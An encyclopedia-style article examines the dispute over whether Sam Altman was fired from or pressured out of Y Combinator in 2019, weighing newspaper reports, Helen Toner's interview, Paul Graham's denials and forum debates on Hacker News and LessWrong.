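# The Hacker News debate over whether Sam Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator

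## Altman's exit from Y Combinator in 2019 and the first press accounts

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, was president of the startup investor Y Combinator (YC) from 2014 to 2019. When he left, YC said he was changing roles to spend more time on OpenAI. In late 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman and reinstated him within days, two American newspapers reported that YC's leaders had asked him to leave. Helen Toner, who had voted to fire him as an OpenAI director, told an interviewer in May 2024 that YC had fired him too. Paul Graham, YC's co-founder, denied this. People have argued about his exit ever since, many of them on Hacker News, a forum that YC owns.

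Part of the disagreement is over the word "fired". To fire someone is to use authority over them to remove them from a post. But colleagues can also pressure a person into resigning, so that nobody formally dismisses them. An ultimatum to give up one of two jobs is harder to classify, because the person loses a job whichever one they choose.

### Y Combinator, Altman and OpenAI

Graham and his wife, Jessica Livingston, founded YC in 2005 with Robert Tappan Morris and Trevor Blackwell. In Altman's time, the firm took in a group of very young companies, called a batch, twice a year. By 2019 it was investing $150,000 in each company and coaching the founders for three months. The program ended with a Demo Day, when the founders presented to outside investors. Airbnb and Dropbox went through the program.

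Hacker News is a site where programmers and founders submit links, vote on them and argue in the comments. Graham built it to demonstrate Arc, a programming language he was developing, and launched it as Startup News in February 2007, according to the *Timeline of Y Combinator*.

Altman was in YC's first batch, in 2005, as a founder of Loopt, a phone app that showed users where their friends were. Loopt never found many users, and the payments company Green Dot bought it in 2012 for $43.4 million. By then Altman was already a part-time partner at YC, but Graham wanted him in a larger role. In *Sam Altman for President*, Graham (2014) wrote that he had spent over a year recruiting Altman. He explained that YC had to grow and that he himself was not the best person to grow it. He and Livingston thought Altman was better suited to the job than anyone they had met in nine years, and he called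 Altman "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent".

In that post Graham gave up running YC and kept only his office hours, the meetings in which he advised founders. So by 2019 Graham, whom the first press report would credit with removing Altman, had not led the firm for five years. Any influence he still had over the presidency came perhaps from his standing as a founder of YC or his long friendship with Altman, rather than from running the firm.

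Altman in turn handed over much of the daily work. In *YC Changes*, Altman (2016) put Michael Seibel in charge of the core program and Ali Rowghani in charge of a fund for more mature companies. He changed his own title to President of YC Group, which included all the units, and took on the job of starting new ones.

Altman had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Livingston among its original backers. In the 2016 post, he listed it as one of four groups supported by YC Research, the firm's research arm. At that stage, his work on OpenAI could still be considered part of his work for YC. Two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, ran the laboratory from day to day through 2017, and Altman checked in about once a week. By 2018, he was spending more of his time on OpenAI and less at YC.

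### The announcements of 2019

YC announced the change on Friday 8 March 2019, in a blog post titled "Updates from YC". Most of the post was about growth. Y Combinator (2019) reported more than 12,000 applicants for the winter batch and over 200 companies funded, a quarter more than in the previous batch. YC was also splitting Demo Day into two parallel stages and looking for premises in San Francisco.

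*Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down*, an article by Shweta Modgil in the trade publication People Matters, quotes the short passage that announced the news about Altman. The passage began, "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC". According to the passage, he had passed his operational duties to other partners and would have more time for OpenAI, while still sharing responsibility for YC's long-term success. It added that little would change in how YC operated, since it was a partnership.

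Reuters reported the same day, in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator* (Somerville, 2019), that Altman would work more on artificial intelligence "while remaining chairman". This differs slightly from YC's announcement, because "remaining" implies that he was already chairman, and the title he had given himself in 2016 was president. The reporter may simply have been condensing the news on a Friday evening. Still, the chairmanship was unclear from its first day, as the quoted passage gives neither its start date nor its powers.

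Three days later, on 11 March, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors and pay them returns up to a fixed cap, with Altman as its chief executive. The two announcements are equally consistent with a planned move from one job to the other and with YC's partners knowing what was coming at OpenAI and objecting. Such a company takes more than a few days to set up, so the order of the announcements is a poor guide to the order of the decisions. This matters because Graham, in his May 2024 statement, described the exit as a choice that the new subsidiary had forced.

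YC did not name a successor until May, when it chose Geoff Ralston, one of its partners. Altman wrote the announcement himself, saying that OpenAI had turned out to be more exciting and more complex than he had imagined and that he was glad to be able to concentrate on it. Most of the Hacker News comments under the post were congratulations to Ralston. Seibel thanked Altman there for his five years, and Ralston said he would keep asking Altman for advice. The warm tone is weak evidence about whether the handover was amicable, because colleagues tend to write in much the same way after an unpleasant parting.

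By April 2024, the March 2019 post on YC's blog still described the applicants, the two stages and the search for offices, but it no longer contained Altman's name or the word "chairman". The short biography YC now puts under his old posts lists him as president from 2014 to 2019 and gives no later title.

Accounts differ on how the wording changed. In the New Yorker in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz placed the sentence about Altman becoming chairman in the May post about the new president, in a note marked with an asterisk. They wrote that a version revised a few months later had Altman stepping away from "any formal position at YC", and that this phrase was later removed. Their account cannot be complete, because the claim first appeared in March. Somerville reported the chairmanship on 8 March, and Modgil took the sentence from the post announcing that Altman was stepping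 down. Either YC used the sentence in both posts, or Farrow and Marantz mistook one post for the other. YC could have deleted it from the March post at any time between that month and April 2024.

The two wordings are hard to reconcile, because chairman is about as formal a position as a firm has. The newspapers that later looked into the matter concluded that Altman had never held the post, rather than that he had taken it and given it up within months. The Wall Street Journal contradicted the claim in December 2023. In April 2024, the San Francisco Business Times stated in a headline that Altman was not on YC's board and asked why he would claim to chair it.

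If they are right, YC told the public something untrue about the terms of its president's departure, then corrected the post by deleting the claim without adding a notice. The claim also made the exit look gentler than it was. A firm that has lost confidence in its president does not usually make him chairman, so readers of the post in March 2019 had good reason to think he was leaving on his own terms.

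The chairman title remained in use after the blog post was gone, and as late as 2021 it appeared in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Altman told the New Yorker that he learned of this only much later. That is believable, since lawyers often assemble the biographies in such filings from older ones. But investors rely on these documents, and Altman was best placed to check his own biography. The filing shows how widely the claim had spread, but it does little to explain why he left Y Combinator.

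### The newspaper reports of late 2023

For more than four years, hardly anyone outside YC had reason to doubt the official account of Altman's departure. Then, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and reporters began to look into his earlier jobs.

The Washington Post published the first account, on 22 November, citing three unnamed people. They said that Graham, who had been Altman's mentor, flew from Britain to San Francisco to remove him in person. The Post summarised the reasons as a pattern of clashes that some people attributed to a "self-serving approach". One insider described Altman's way of running things as a "school of loose management" in which the priority was "what's in it for me".

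The Post's three sources said that Graham had asked Altman to leave, but one of the headlines on the story said that Altman had "been fired before". The stronger wording spread further, so people who read the story second-hand read about a dismissal. In *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*, a summary for the news site Futurism, Al-Sibai wrote that Graham had done "the sacking" and had come to give his protégé "the boot". Graham had crossed an ocean to make the request, however, and few people would treat such a request as optional.

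The Wall Street Journal published its account a month later, on 24 December, in a long article by Deepa Seetharaman about how Altman had lost the confidence of senior people at Loopt, YC and OpenAI and had recovered each time. She reported that the increasing time he spent on OpenAI had "riled longtime partners" at YC, who began to lose confidence in his leadership. The firm's leaders asked him to resign, she wrote, and he gave up the presidency in March 2019. Seetharaman stated this as fact, without attributing it to a source. A newspaper normally does that only when it is confident in its reporting, but readers can't tell who the sources were or how close they had been to the events.

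The two papers agree that people at YC wanted Altman to leave and initiated his exit, but they emphasize different reasons. The Journal began with his absences from YC, which could have exasperated his partners even if he had done nothing dishonest. The insider in the Post criticized his character. Both complaints may be true, and partners who resent an absence will often attribute it to selfishness. The difference matters to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about how Altman runs OpenAI, but the Journal's phrase about losing faith in him "as a leader" could cover either complaint.

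Seetharaman also quoted a participant by name, which the Post's account of the removal did not. Graham told her that his wife had made the decision. "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me," he said. He added that "it would be wrong to use the word 'fired' because he agreed immediately."

Graham's first remark and the Post's story of the flight from Britain could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Graham could have delivered a decision that Livingston had made, and three people who knew of the trip could have assumed the decision was his. In the words the Journal printed, he did not deny that someone had asked Altman to leave, and Altman must have been agreeing to some request or proposal.

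The argument against the word "fired" is weaker than it first appears. How quickly a person accepts a request to resign shows how he took it, but not who wanted him gone or what would have happened if he had refused. Many dismissals end in a resignation because both sides find that more comfortable. Graham's reluctance to use the word still has some merit. If Altman already meant to commit to OpenAI and Livingston only made him say so, "fired" wrongly suggests a fight. Whether the word fits depends on what Livingston would have done if Altman had said no, which Graham's two sentences do not cover.

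Graham's remarks attracted far less notice than the Post's headline had. His objection to the word "fired" had been in print for five months when Toner told her interviewer that YC had fired Altman.

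## Helen Toner's interview and Paul Graham's reply, May 2024

Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and resigned in late 2023, soon after Altman's return. At first she said little about his dismissal, because a law firm was investigating it for OpenAI until March 2024. On 26 May she and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, defended the decision in The Economist. Two days later The TED AI Show, a podcast, released a long interview with Toner, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quoted a post in which she said she had recorded it a few weeks earlier.

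Most of the interview is about regulation. It begins with Toner's account of November 2023, which includes one sentence about Altman's exit from YC. In 2025 she still recommended the interview as a description of the basics, but told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that she had not been able to share everything in it.

### Her examples from OpenAI

Toner's main charge was that Altman had for years made it hard for the board to supervise the company. She said he withheld information, misrepresented what was happening there and was "in some cases outright lying to the board", and she gave four examples.

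Altman did not tell the directors in advance that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said they "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". On 29 May, Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events, but he did not deny this omission. He said that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed wider release plans with the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim review posted online, cites a report in The Atlantic that employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, with the highest guess being 100,000.

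So the release probably seemed minor at the time, but at least one other director remembered the board being unhappy about it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk took the company and Altman to trial. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reported that Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. Toner repeated her account under oath. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported her saying that she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

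Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, although he constantly described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. In February 2024, OpenAI had said that it put the fund in his name because this was the quickest way to start, that it always meant this to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. By April he no longer owned it. If OpenAI's explanation is true, Altman was not enriching himself, but he still had no obvious reason not to tell the board about the arrangement.

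Toner's claim about safety was more serious but vaguer. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked. She gave no dates or details. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, lent the claim some support at the 2026 trial. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Her testimony makes Toner's claim easier to believe but doesn't confirm it, because Altman made that statement to an executive and not to the directors.

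Her last example was Altman's attempt to remove her from the board. In October 2023 she co-published a research paper that was more favorable to Anthropic, a competitor, than to OpenAI. Altman then "started lying to other board members", she said, to push her off the board. The New York Times had reported, citing unnamed people, that he told other directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported more mildly that he had "left a misleading perception" of what another director thought. The directors compared notes on these conversations, but nobody has published the notes. By Toner's own account they were already discussing whether to fire him, so the incident could not have prompted those discussions, though it may have strengthened their case.

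She added that two executives had come forward that October with their own complaints, spoken of "psychological abuse" and sent the board screenshots. Press reports identified them as Murati and Ilya Sutskever. Lawyers for both denied that their clients had approached the board, and Murati said she had only given feedback when directors asked for it.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer said that Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever had all testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman said he disagreed, The Mendocino Voice reported. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk had sued over OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

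### Her sentence about Y Combinator

The podcast's host, Bilawal Sidhu, asked Toner why there had been so much pressure to bring Altman back. She said that employees had feared the company would collapse, and that some were afraid of Altman. She said reporting since November had revealed that he was "actually fired from his previous job at Y Combinator", and that this was "hushed up at the time". She added that the managers at Loopt, another of his earlier jobs, had apparently asked its board twice to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". She concluded that the personalities on OpenAI's board had not caused the trouble there.

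Toner was therefore repeating what she had read about YC. She joined OpenAI's board two years after Altman left YC, and she claimed no firsthand knowledge of his departure. She saw his conduct at OpenAI for herself over several years, but that isn't evidence about what happened at YC in 2019.

Toner did not exaggerate the Washington Post's story much. Its text, as well as its headline, described a dismissal. The sentence reproduced in *Sam Altman and Paul Graham had a social relationship*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, says Graham flew in "to give his protégé the boot". It is harder to excuse her for leaving out Graham's objection to the word "fired", which the Journal had printed in December. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* suggests that she had missed the Journal's article, but also notes that her story about Loopt's managers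 seems to have come from it. If so, she had either read the article and left out Graham's objection or learned its contents second-hand.

The "hushed up" claim has better support. In its 2019 announcement, YC gave no hint of pressure on Altman and said he would become chairman, a position he seems never to have held.

### The reply from OpenAI's new directors

Sidhu sent Altman a transcript before releasing the episode and invited him to respond. Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's new board, replied with a statement that Sidhu read at the end of the episode. Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He said a review by the law firm WilmerHale had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its work, its finances, or its statements to customers, investors and partners. He added that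 more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

Later that week Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, answered the Economist article. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they agreed AI needs effective regulation but did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

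They addressed only one of Toner's four examples, the launch of ChatGPT. Like Altman, they pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project and ran on a model that had already been available for eight months. This explains why nobody thought the launch important, but it doesn't refute her claim that the board did not know about it. They did not specifically respond to her examples about the Startup Fund, the safety processes or the attempt to remove her.

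WilmerHale's conclusion rebuts Toner less than Taylor implied. She had accused Altman of misleading the board, and the matters WilmerHale ruled out do not include his statements to the board. In its summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a "loss of trust" between Altman and the directors. It also said that the directors had acted within their discretion and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers thought he had lied.

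Taylor and Summers knew the findings and kept Altman, which is some evidence in his favor, since they are unlikely to have done so if they had seen proof of serious lying. Their own experience of him is weaker evidence, because a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has a strong reason to be open with the directors who replaced the ones he fell out with.

Taylor's statement did not mention YC. Graham answered that part of the interview himself.

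### Graham's statement of 30 May

Graham wrote on X on 30 May that he was tired of hearing that YC fired Altman. He said it wasn't true and gave his account of what happened in a few sentences.

Graham begins his reply by saying that Altman was "running both YC and OpenAI" for several years. This is a loose description, since Brockman and Sutskever handled OpenAI's daily business through 2017. But YC had clearly tolerated some form of the double role since 2015, so Graham needed to explain why it stopped doing so in 2019.

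Graham explained that when OpenAI "announced" it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, "we (specifically Jessica)" spoke to Altman about his job at YC. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because YC had announced Altman's departure three days before OpenAI announced the subsidiary. Livingston would have raised the matter after YC had already said he was leaving.

The most likely explanation is that Livingston learned of the plan privately before the public did, and that Graham used "announced" loosely when he wrote about it five years later. That is a small error and doesn't undermine the rest of his account. But it means the public dates can't confirm his account, because he did not say when she learned of the plan or when she spoke to Altman. YC did not name a successor until May, which is equally consistent with the subsidiary having forced a decision at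 short notice and with YC having run out of patience.

According to Graham, Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, "we should find ...". This matches what Graham told the Journal in December 2023, that the decision was his wife's and that Altman accepted it at once. The condition about OpenAI is new, since the Journal had not quoted Graham as saying that Altman could have kept the presidency by giving up OpenAI.

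In the last two sentences of his reply, Graham wrote that he and Livingston would also have accepted Altman finding someone else to be chief executive of OpenAI. They "didn't want him to leave", only to choose one of the two jobs. Nobody can check what they would have done. The two options were also less equal than they sound, since OpenAI was about to present Altman to investors as the head of its new company, and withdrawing then would have been awkward. But if Graham is right, neither he nor Livingston had decided that Altman was unfit to run YC.

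Graham contradicts the Post on that point, since its sources said he had come to San Francisco to remove Altman. He did not mention the trip, so he may have made it for a less drastic reason. His account conflicts less with the Journal's report that YC's leaders had asked Altman to resign. Telling someone who has already committed to one job that he must choose between two is close to asking him to resign from the other, and a reporter might well summarize it that way.

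Graham neither confirmed nor denied the Journal's other finding, that longtime partners were losing faith in Altman. His "we" appears to mean himself and Livingston, who could have been content with Altman even if the partners wanted him gone. Graham also did not respond to the complaint in the Post of self-serving conduct, or explain why Altman did not become chairman. The last omission is awkward for him because, if the founders wanted only a full-time president and had nothing against Altman, making him chairman would have been an easy way to keep him.

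*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* nevertheless accepts Graham's word and calls Toner's claim false. It argues that he and Livingston would have had no reason to defend Altman if they had fired him, and that they are too rich and powerful for him to coerce. But they might have defended him out of friendship or to protect Y Combinator's reputation. Graham also had a financial interest, though he seems to have known little about it.

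### The $10 million investment

Answering questions on X after the statement, Graham said he had only just learned that a YC fund had invested $10 million in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. YC was already publicly known to have a stake in OpenAI. Gruber (2026) quotes a December 2023 piece in which the AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote that YC owned part of OpenAI, and that Altman, as a part-owner of YC, therefore had an indirect interest in it. Altman confirmed the indirect interest in court in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

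Graham's admission was candid, and it shows how far he was from YC's business. His whole account depends on the subsidiary, yet he had not known that YC invested in it. If the fund invested while Altman was still president, Altman had an interest on both sides of the deal, which would have given YC another reason to make him choose, one that Graham could not have taken into account. He is a good source for what he and his wife, Livingston, wanted, and a fairly good one for a conversation that she led. He may not have known what the partners thought of Altman or what passed between YC and OpenAI.

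The investment is also relevant to Graham's motives. Gruber, citing an unnamed source, reports that YC owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, a stake worth over $5 billion at the company's 2026 valuation of $852 billion. He argues that journalists who quote Graham on Altman's character should disclose the stake. That seems right for 2026. The stake is a weaker explanation for what Graham said in May 2024, when OpenAI was worth far less, and weaker still for what he said in December 2023, when he first objected in print to the word "fired".

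## How Hacker News argued over the exit in 2023 and 2024

The Hacker News story about Altman's dismissal from OpenAI on 17 November 2023 had 5,341 votes within days, the third-highest total in the site's history. So many people were reading the thread that a moderator asked them to use private browser windows, which put less load on the server.

In *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal?*, the user soneca asked why the news of Altman's firing had received more votes than the death of Steve Jobs. Another user, crazygringo, replied that front-page stories generally received more votes by 2023. The average was about 63 votes in the week Jobs died and about 146 in the week Altman was fired, so the 4,338 votes for Jobs were equivalent to roughly 10,000 in 2023.

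Other users attributed the interest to Altman's past at YC. One, abetusk, described Hacker News as "the water cooler of the startup and Silicon Valley world" and said that Altman had dealt personally with many founders, most of whom spoke very well of him. abetusk also guessed that most of the site's highest-scoring users had some connection to YC. Nobody in the thread tested that guess, but it is a reason not to assume that opinion on the site represents programmers in general.

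Several people in soneca's thread mentioned that Altman had run YC, but none wrote that YC had asked him to leave. The Washington Post had not yet published its story, and these users apparently still accepted the official account from 2019. One thread can't show what everyone on the forum knew, but it fits Toner's later claim that YC had kept the matter quiet, since even people who followed the firm closely treated his departure as unremarkable.

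Another commenter in the thread, codeptualize, described how companies usually avoid a scandal when an executive leaves. They move the person to a less important role, or announce that he wants more time with his family or is looking for a new challenge. Codeptualize was contrasting this with the bluntness of OpenAI's board, but it also fairly describes YC's March 2019 announcement that Altman would become chairman and have more time for OpenAI. Companies announce voluntary departures in the same way, so the resemblance doesn't show that he was forced out.

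### Whether an accepted ultimatum is a firing

Graham's May 2024 statement shifted the argument toward the word "fired". Some of the most careful reasoning about it took place on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, where the claim-by-claim review of Toner's interview appeared. The reviewer called her claim about YC false, and several commenters disagreed.

One commenter went back to the Wall Street Journal's December 2023 article and thought most readers would conclude from it that YC had fired Altman. Graham rejected the word "fired" because Altman had agreed immediately, but the commenter thought this made no sense, writing, "Agreeing to be fired is still being fired."

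Another commenter accepted Graham's later account of a choice between two jobs but still called the exit a firing. In the commenter's view, YC told Altman to give up OpenAI or lose the presidency, then removed him when he kept OpenAI. The commenter also accused Altman of "shenanigans" over the titles of chairman and adviser as he left, and took them as a further sign that YC had fired him.

Developer Herald's *Unpacking Sam Altman's Exit from Y Combinator* (2024) describes similar reactions to Graham's post, but doesn't identify the commenters, the site they were writing on, or how many people agreed with them. One commenter thought Altman's exit was a firing, like that of an employee who works from home too much and whose employer tells him to come into the office or find another job.

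The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't settle the matter. If an employee could keep his job by coming into the office but leaves because he prefers to work at home, many people would say he quit. They would be more likely to call it a firing if the employer made the demand knowing he would refuse. Altman's case is hard for the same reason. He could apparently have stayed at YC by giving up the leadership of OpenAI, but by March 2019 Livingston may have had little doubt that he would choose OpenAI.

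Another commenter quoted by Developer Herald argued that in most organizations, taking a second full-time job as chief executive would be an obvious conflict of interest and would end in dismissal. In this view, Silicon Valley handles such cases more politely to protect relationships and reputations. This argument makes it easier to believe that YC forced Altman out, but it also makes the reason less damaging to him, because a firm can insist on a full-time president without thinking the current one is dishonest.

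If Graham's account is accurate, the rest of the argument is about whether "fired" is the right word. Both sides would agree that YC demanded that Altman choose between YC and OpenAI, and that he lost the presidency because he chose OpenAI. People will tend to say "fired" if they care about who started the process, but not if they care about whether he could have stayed.

The facts are also disputed, because the Journal did not report any offer to let Altman stay. The first LessWrong commenter would have been surprised if its reporter had known about such an offer and still written that YC's leaders "asked him to resign", since that would have been close to a plain falsehood. But she may not have known, either because Graham didn't mention the offer to her or because the people who told her about the resignation had never heard of it. The commenter was also uncertain, and allowed that the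 Journal might have quoted Graham selectively.

### Graham as a witness

One commenter in Developer Herald's account asked why Graham had waited months to correct a story carried by a major newspaper, and suspected that he was protecting Altman's reputation at a difficult time. The suspicion is reasonable, but the delay is weak evidence for it. Graham had already objected to the word "fired" in the Journal in December, and Toner's interview, released two days before his statement, had just brought the claim to a new audience.

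The change in Graham's defense is more of a problem. In December he relied on Altman's immediate agreement, and in May on the choice Livingston had given Altman. The two are compatible, and newspapers often print only a sentence or two from a long conversation. Still, the choice is a much better argument against the word "fired", so it is odd that the weaker one was printed first.

Graham's friendship with Altman gives him a motive to soften the story, but that motive affects some parts of his account more than others. He admits that Livingston raised the question of the presidency and that Altman responded to her. The 2019 announcement had presented the move as a simple change of role, so this admission doesn't help Altman, and Graham is probably telling the truth about it. His statement that the couple would have been happy for Altman to stay helps Altman more and is harder to check, so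 a reader could still be unsure about it.

### From Y Combinator to trust in OpenAI

The dispute matters beyond YC because many people see the exit as part of a pattern. Al-Sibai, in *It Is Happening Again*, retold the Post's story under the line "Why does this keep happening?" Toner made a similar case in her interview. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Managers at Loopt reportedly asked its board twice to fire Altman, YC's leaders reportedly asked him to resign, and OpenAI's board dismissed him for a lack of candor.
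2. These were different people in different organizations, and Altman is what the cases have in common.
3. His own conduct is therefore a likelier explanation than three separate misunderstandings, and each complaint makes the others more believable.
4. Outsiders should therefore put less trust in what he tells them about OpenAI, especially where they cannot check it.

The third step depends on the complaints being independent, and in one respect they are. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman five days before the Post reported on his exit from YC, and Toner said she was relying on reporting published since then. The press accounts therefore can't have influenced the board's decision.

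The influence could have run the other way. The people who talked to reporters about YC did so after OpenAI's board had publicly accused Altman of not being candid, and the accusation may have changed how they remembered an old quarrel. Reporters were also looking for earlier trouble. They would have had less reason to publish stories about colleagues who had been content with him, and such selective reporting can make a pattern appear in almost any long career.

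The reviewer on LessWrong made a stronger version of this objection, guessing that at nearly any company in the S&P 500, a journalist could find at least five employees willing to say anonymously that the chief executive was frightening or manipulative. The reviewer argued that readers should therefore ignore such general complaints and look for specific allegations with evidence or for credible people who give their names. The guess is plausible, though the reviewer offered no data for it. It also explains only part of the pattern, because it is much less common for managers to go to the board twice, or for a firm's leaders to ask its president to resign, than for employees to be unhappy.

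The YC case has another weakness as evidence of dishonesty, because the partners may have resented only the time Altman spent on OpenAI. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three complaints is twice as likely if Altman habitually misleads colleagues as if he doesn't. If the complaints are independent, together they multiply the odds that he does by eight. But if YC's partners would have objected to an absent president however honest he was, their complaint doesn't change the odds, and the other two multiply them by only four.

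The Post's sources complained about self-serving conduct, which is closer to the accusation at OpenAI. But selfishness is different from lying, and the sources were anonymous. The false announcement that Altman would be chairman is more relevant to honesty, but YC published it, and it is unclear how much of the wording was his.

The 2023 board's case against Altman hardly depends on what happened at YC. Toner said that the four directors who voted to dismiss him had concluded from events at OpenAI that they could not believe what he told them. The LessWrong reviewer rejected her claim about YC and had separate doubts about the OpenAI events. The reviewer accepted that the board had not known about ChatGPT in advance but doubted that this mattered much, and thought that the allegation about safety processes could be serious but lacked any details.

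Hacker News users were arguing about the board's credibility before they knew of the YC story. In the thread on the dismissal, one user reasoned that accusing Altman of lying was legally riskier than issuing a vague statement, which suggested that the directors had grounds for the accusation. In soneca's thread, the user jxi dismissed Toner and McCauley as "inexperienced outsiders" who had no financial stake in OpenAI. The legal risk is better evidence on whether Altman misled the board. Inexperience might explain why the directors handled the dismissal badly, but directors don't need much experience to notice that someone has told them something untrue.

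Toner's mistake, if it was one, may hurt her credibility. Some of her claims about OpenAI rest largely on her word, and a reader who thinks she was careless about YC may wonder whether she was careless elsewhere. But she had only read about YC, and people are usually more reliable about what they have seen themselves.

### Y Combinator's ownership of the forum

Hacker News was an awkward place to hold this debate, because YC owns it and Altman had once been its moderator's boss. In *Two HN Announcements* (2015), Altman made the forum a separate unit within YC, outside the investment business, and promised it "full editorial independence". Its moderator, Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang, would report directly to Altman but could choose to report to YC's Board of Overseers instead. Altman had left YC more than four years before the newspapers wrote about the exit, but YC still owned the site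 and had a stake in OpenAI.

The moderator says his rule is to intervene less when a story concerns YC or a company it has funded. Many users doubt this, and they argued with him about it at length in the autumn of 2024. A user called olalonde had submitted *The AI startup drama that's damaging Y Combinator's reputation*, an article about PearAI, a YC startup that people had accused of copying another company's open-source code editor. The article also claimed that Hacker News seemed to have pushed down a popular post critical of YC. The thread received 85 points and 55 comments, many of them about that claim.

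One user, snakeyjake, compared the critical post with the stories then on the front page and wrote that eight of the top ten had been there longer despite having fewer votes and comments. Another, lopkeny12ko, thought the moderator's assurances were worth little because YC paid him, and summed them up as "Company investigated Company and found that Company did nothing wrong". In the moderator's defense, sanswork said he had never given any reason to doubt his integrity, and freedomben pointed out that a few users can sink a popular post by flagging it, without any conspiracy.

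The moderator confirmed that he had lowered the post. He said it had dropped from first place to fifteenth and spent five hours on the front page, and that he would have pushed a similar article about another company down to about fifty-fifth. When the user took this as an admission, he replied that he had ranked the post lower than its votes would have but higher than he normally would.

Both descriptions can be true, which makes the rule hard to check. Users can see where a story ranks, but only the moderators know where they would have put it if it had nothing to do with YC. The user trowalay suggested publishing every moderation decision, which would let outsiders compare the two.

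The moderator also said that Graham taught him the rule on his first morning, before he had even sat down. He said he follows it because Hacker News is valuable to YC when its users trust it, and risking that trust to hide one bad story would be a "super dumb tradeoff". This argument is more convincing than an appeal to his own honesty, since it gives YC a selfish reason to leave criticism alone. But it works best against censorship that users would notice, because a small change in a story's rank would carry much less risk.

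The rule also leaves dang, the moderator, considerable discretion. Early in 2023, he wrote that users were tired of threads complaining about particular companies, and that he had started pushing such threads down more. He did this to threads about YC startups too, though less than to others. That June, a user called dredmorbius asked him how a change in the ranking of stories about Reddit, which YC had funded, was consistent with the rule. He replied that the site had carried more than 500 threads about Reddit in three weeks. This was a good answer to the charge of suppression, but he also said that he does not announce such changes.

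Threads sometimes drop in rank without a moderator's involvement. In an earlier case involving Reddit, dang explained that software had detected an overheated discussion and lowered its rank while he was busy with other work. In 2026, he reported that a program meant to catch organized voting had kept a YC-related story off the front page, and that moderators reversed the penalty when they found out. Arguments about Altman are often heated and attract many votes quickly, so they could easily trigger either program. Users had also flagged soneca's thread about Altman's dismissal despite its 129 points, and crazygringo could not see why.

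None of this shows that YC suppressed discussion of Altman's exit. The huge thread about his dismissal from OpenAI is some evidence against suppression, because it let the whole forum see YC's former president accused of dishonesty, although not over his conduct at YC. The forum's ties to YC may have had more effect on what people were willing to write. The users most likely to know why Altman left YC were its partners and the founders it had funded, and many of them had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the firm.

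## The New Yorker's account of April 2026 and the debate that followed

Several YC partners eventually talked to reporters anonymously. In April 2026 the New Yorker published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, which Farrow and Marantz had spent more than a year and a half reporting. Most of its roughly 16,000 words are about OpenAI, but a short passage covers Altman's exit from YC. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), a commentary on the article, reproduces that passage and Graham's replies to it.

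### What Farrow and Marantz reported

The New Yorker reported that by 2018, several partners were so frustrated with Altman's behavior that they complained to Graham. According to a column in Inc., the partners alleged that Altman was personally investing in the best startups and had sometimes blocked outside investors, which Altman has denied. These allegations are closer to the self-serving conduct that the Post's sources described in 2023 than to the absences that the Journal emphasized.

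Graham and Livingston then "apparently had a frank conversation with Altman". Afterward, Graham began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Altman told some partners that he would resign as president and become chairman, the title that YC announced and later deleted. Farrow and Marantz added that Graham had been "unambiguous" in private that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him. Graham once told YC colleagues that, before the removal, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

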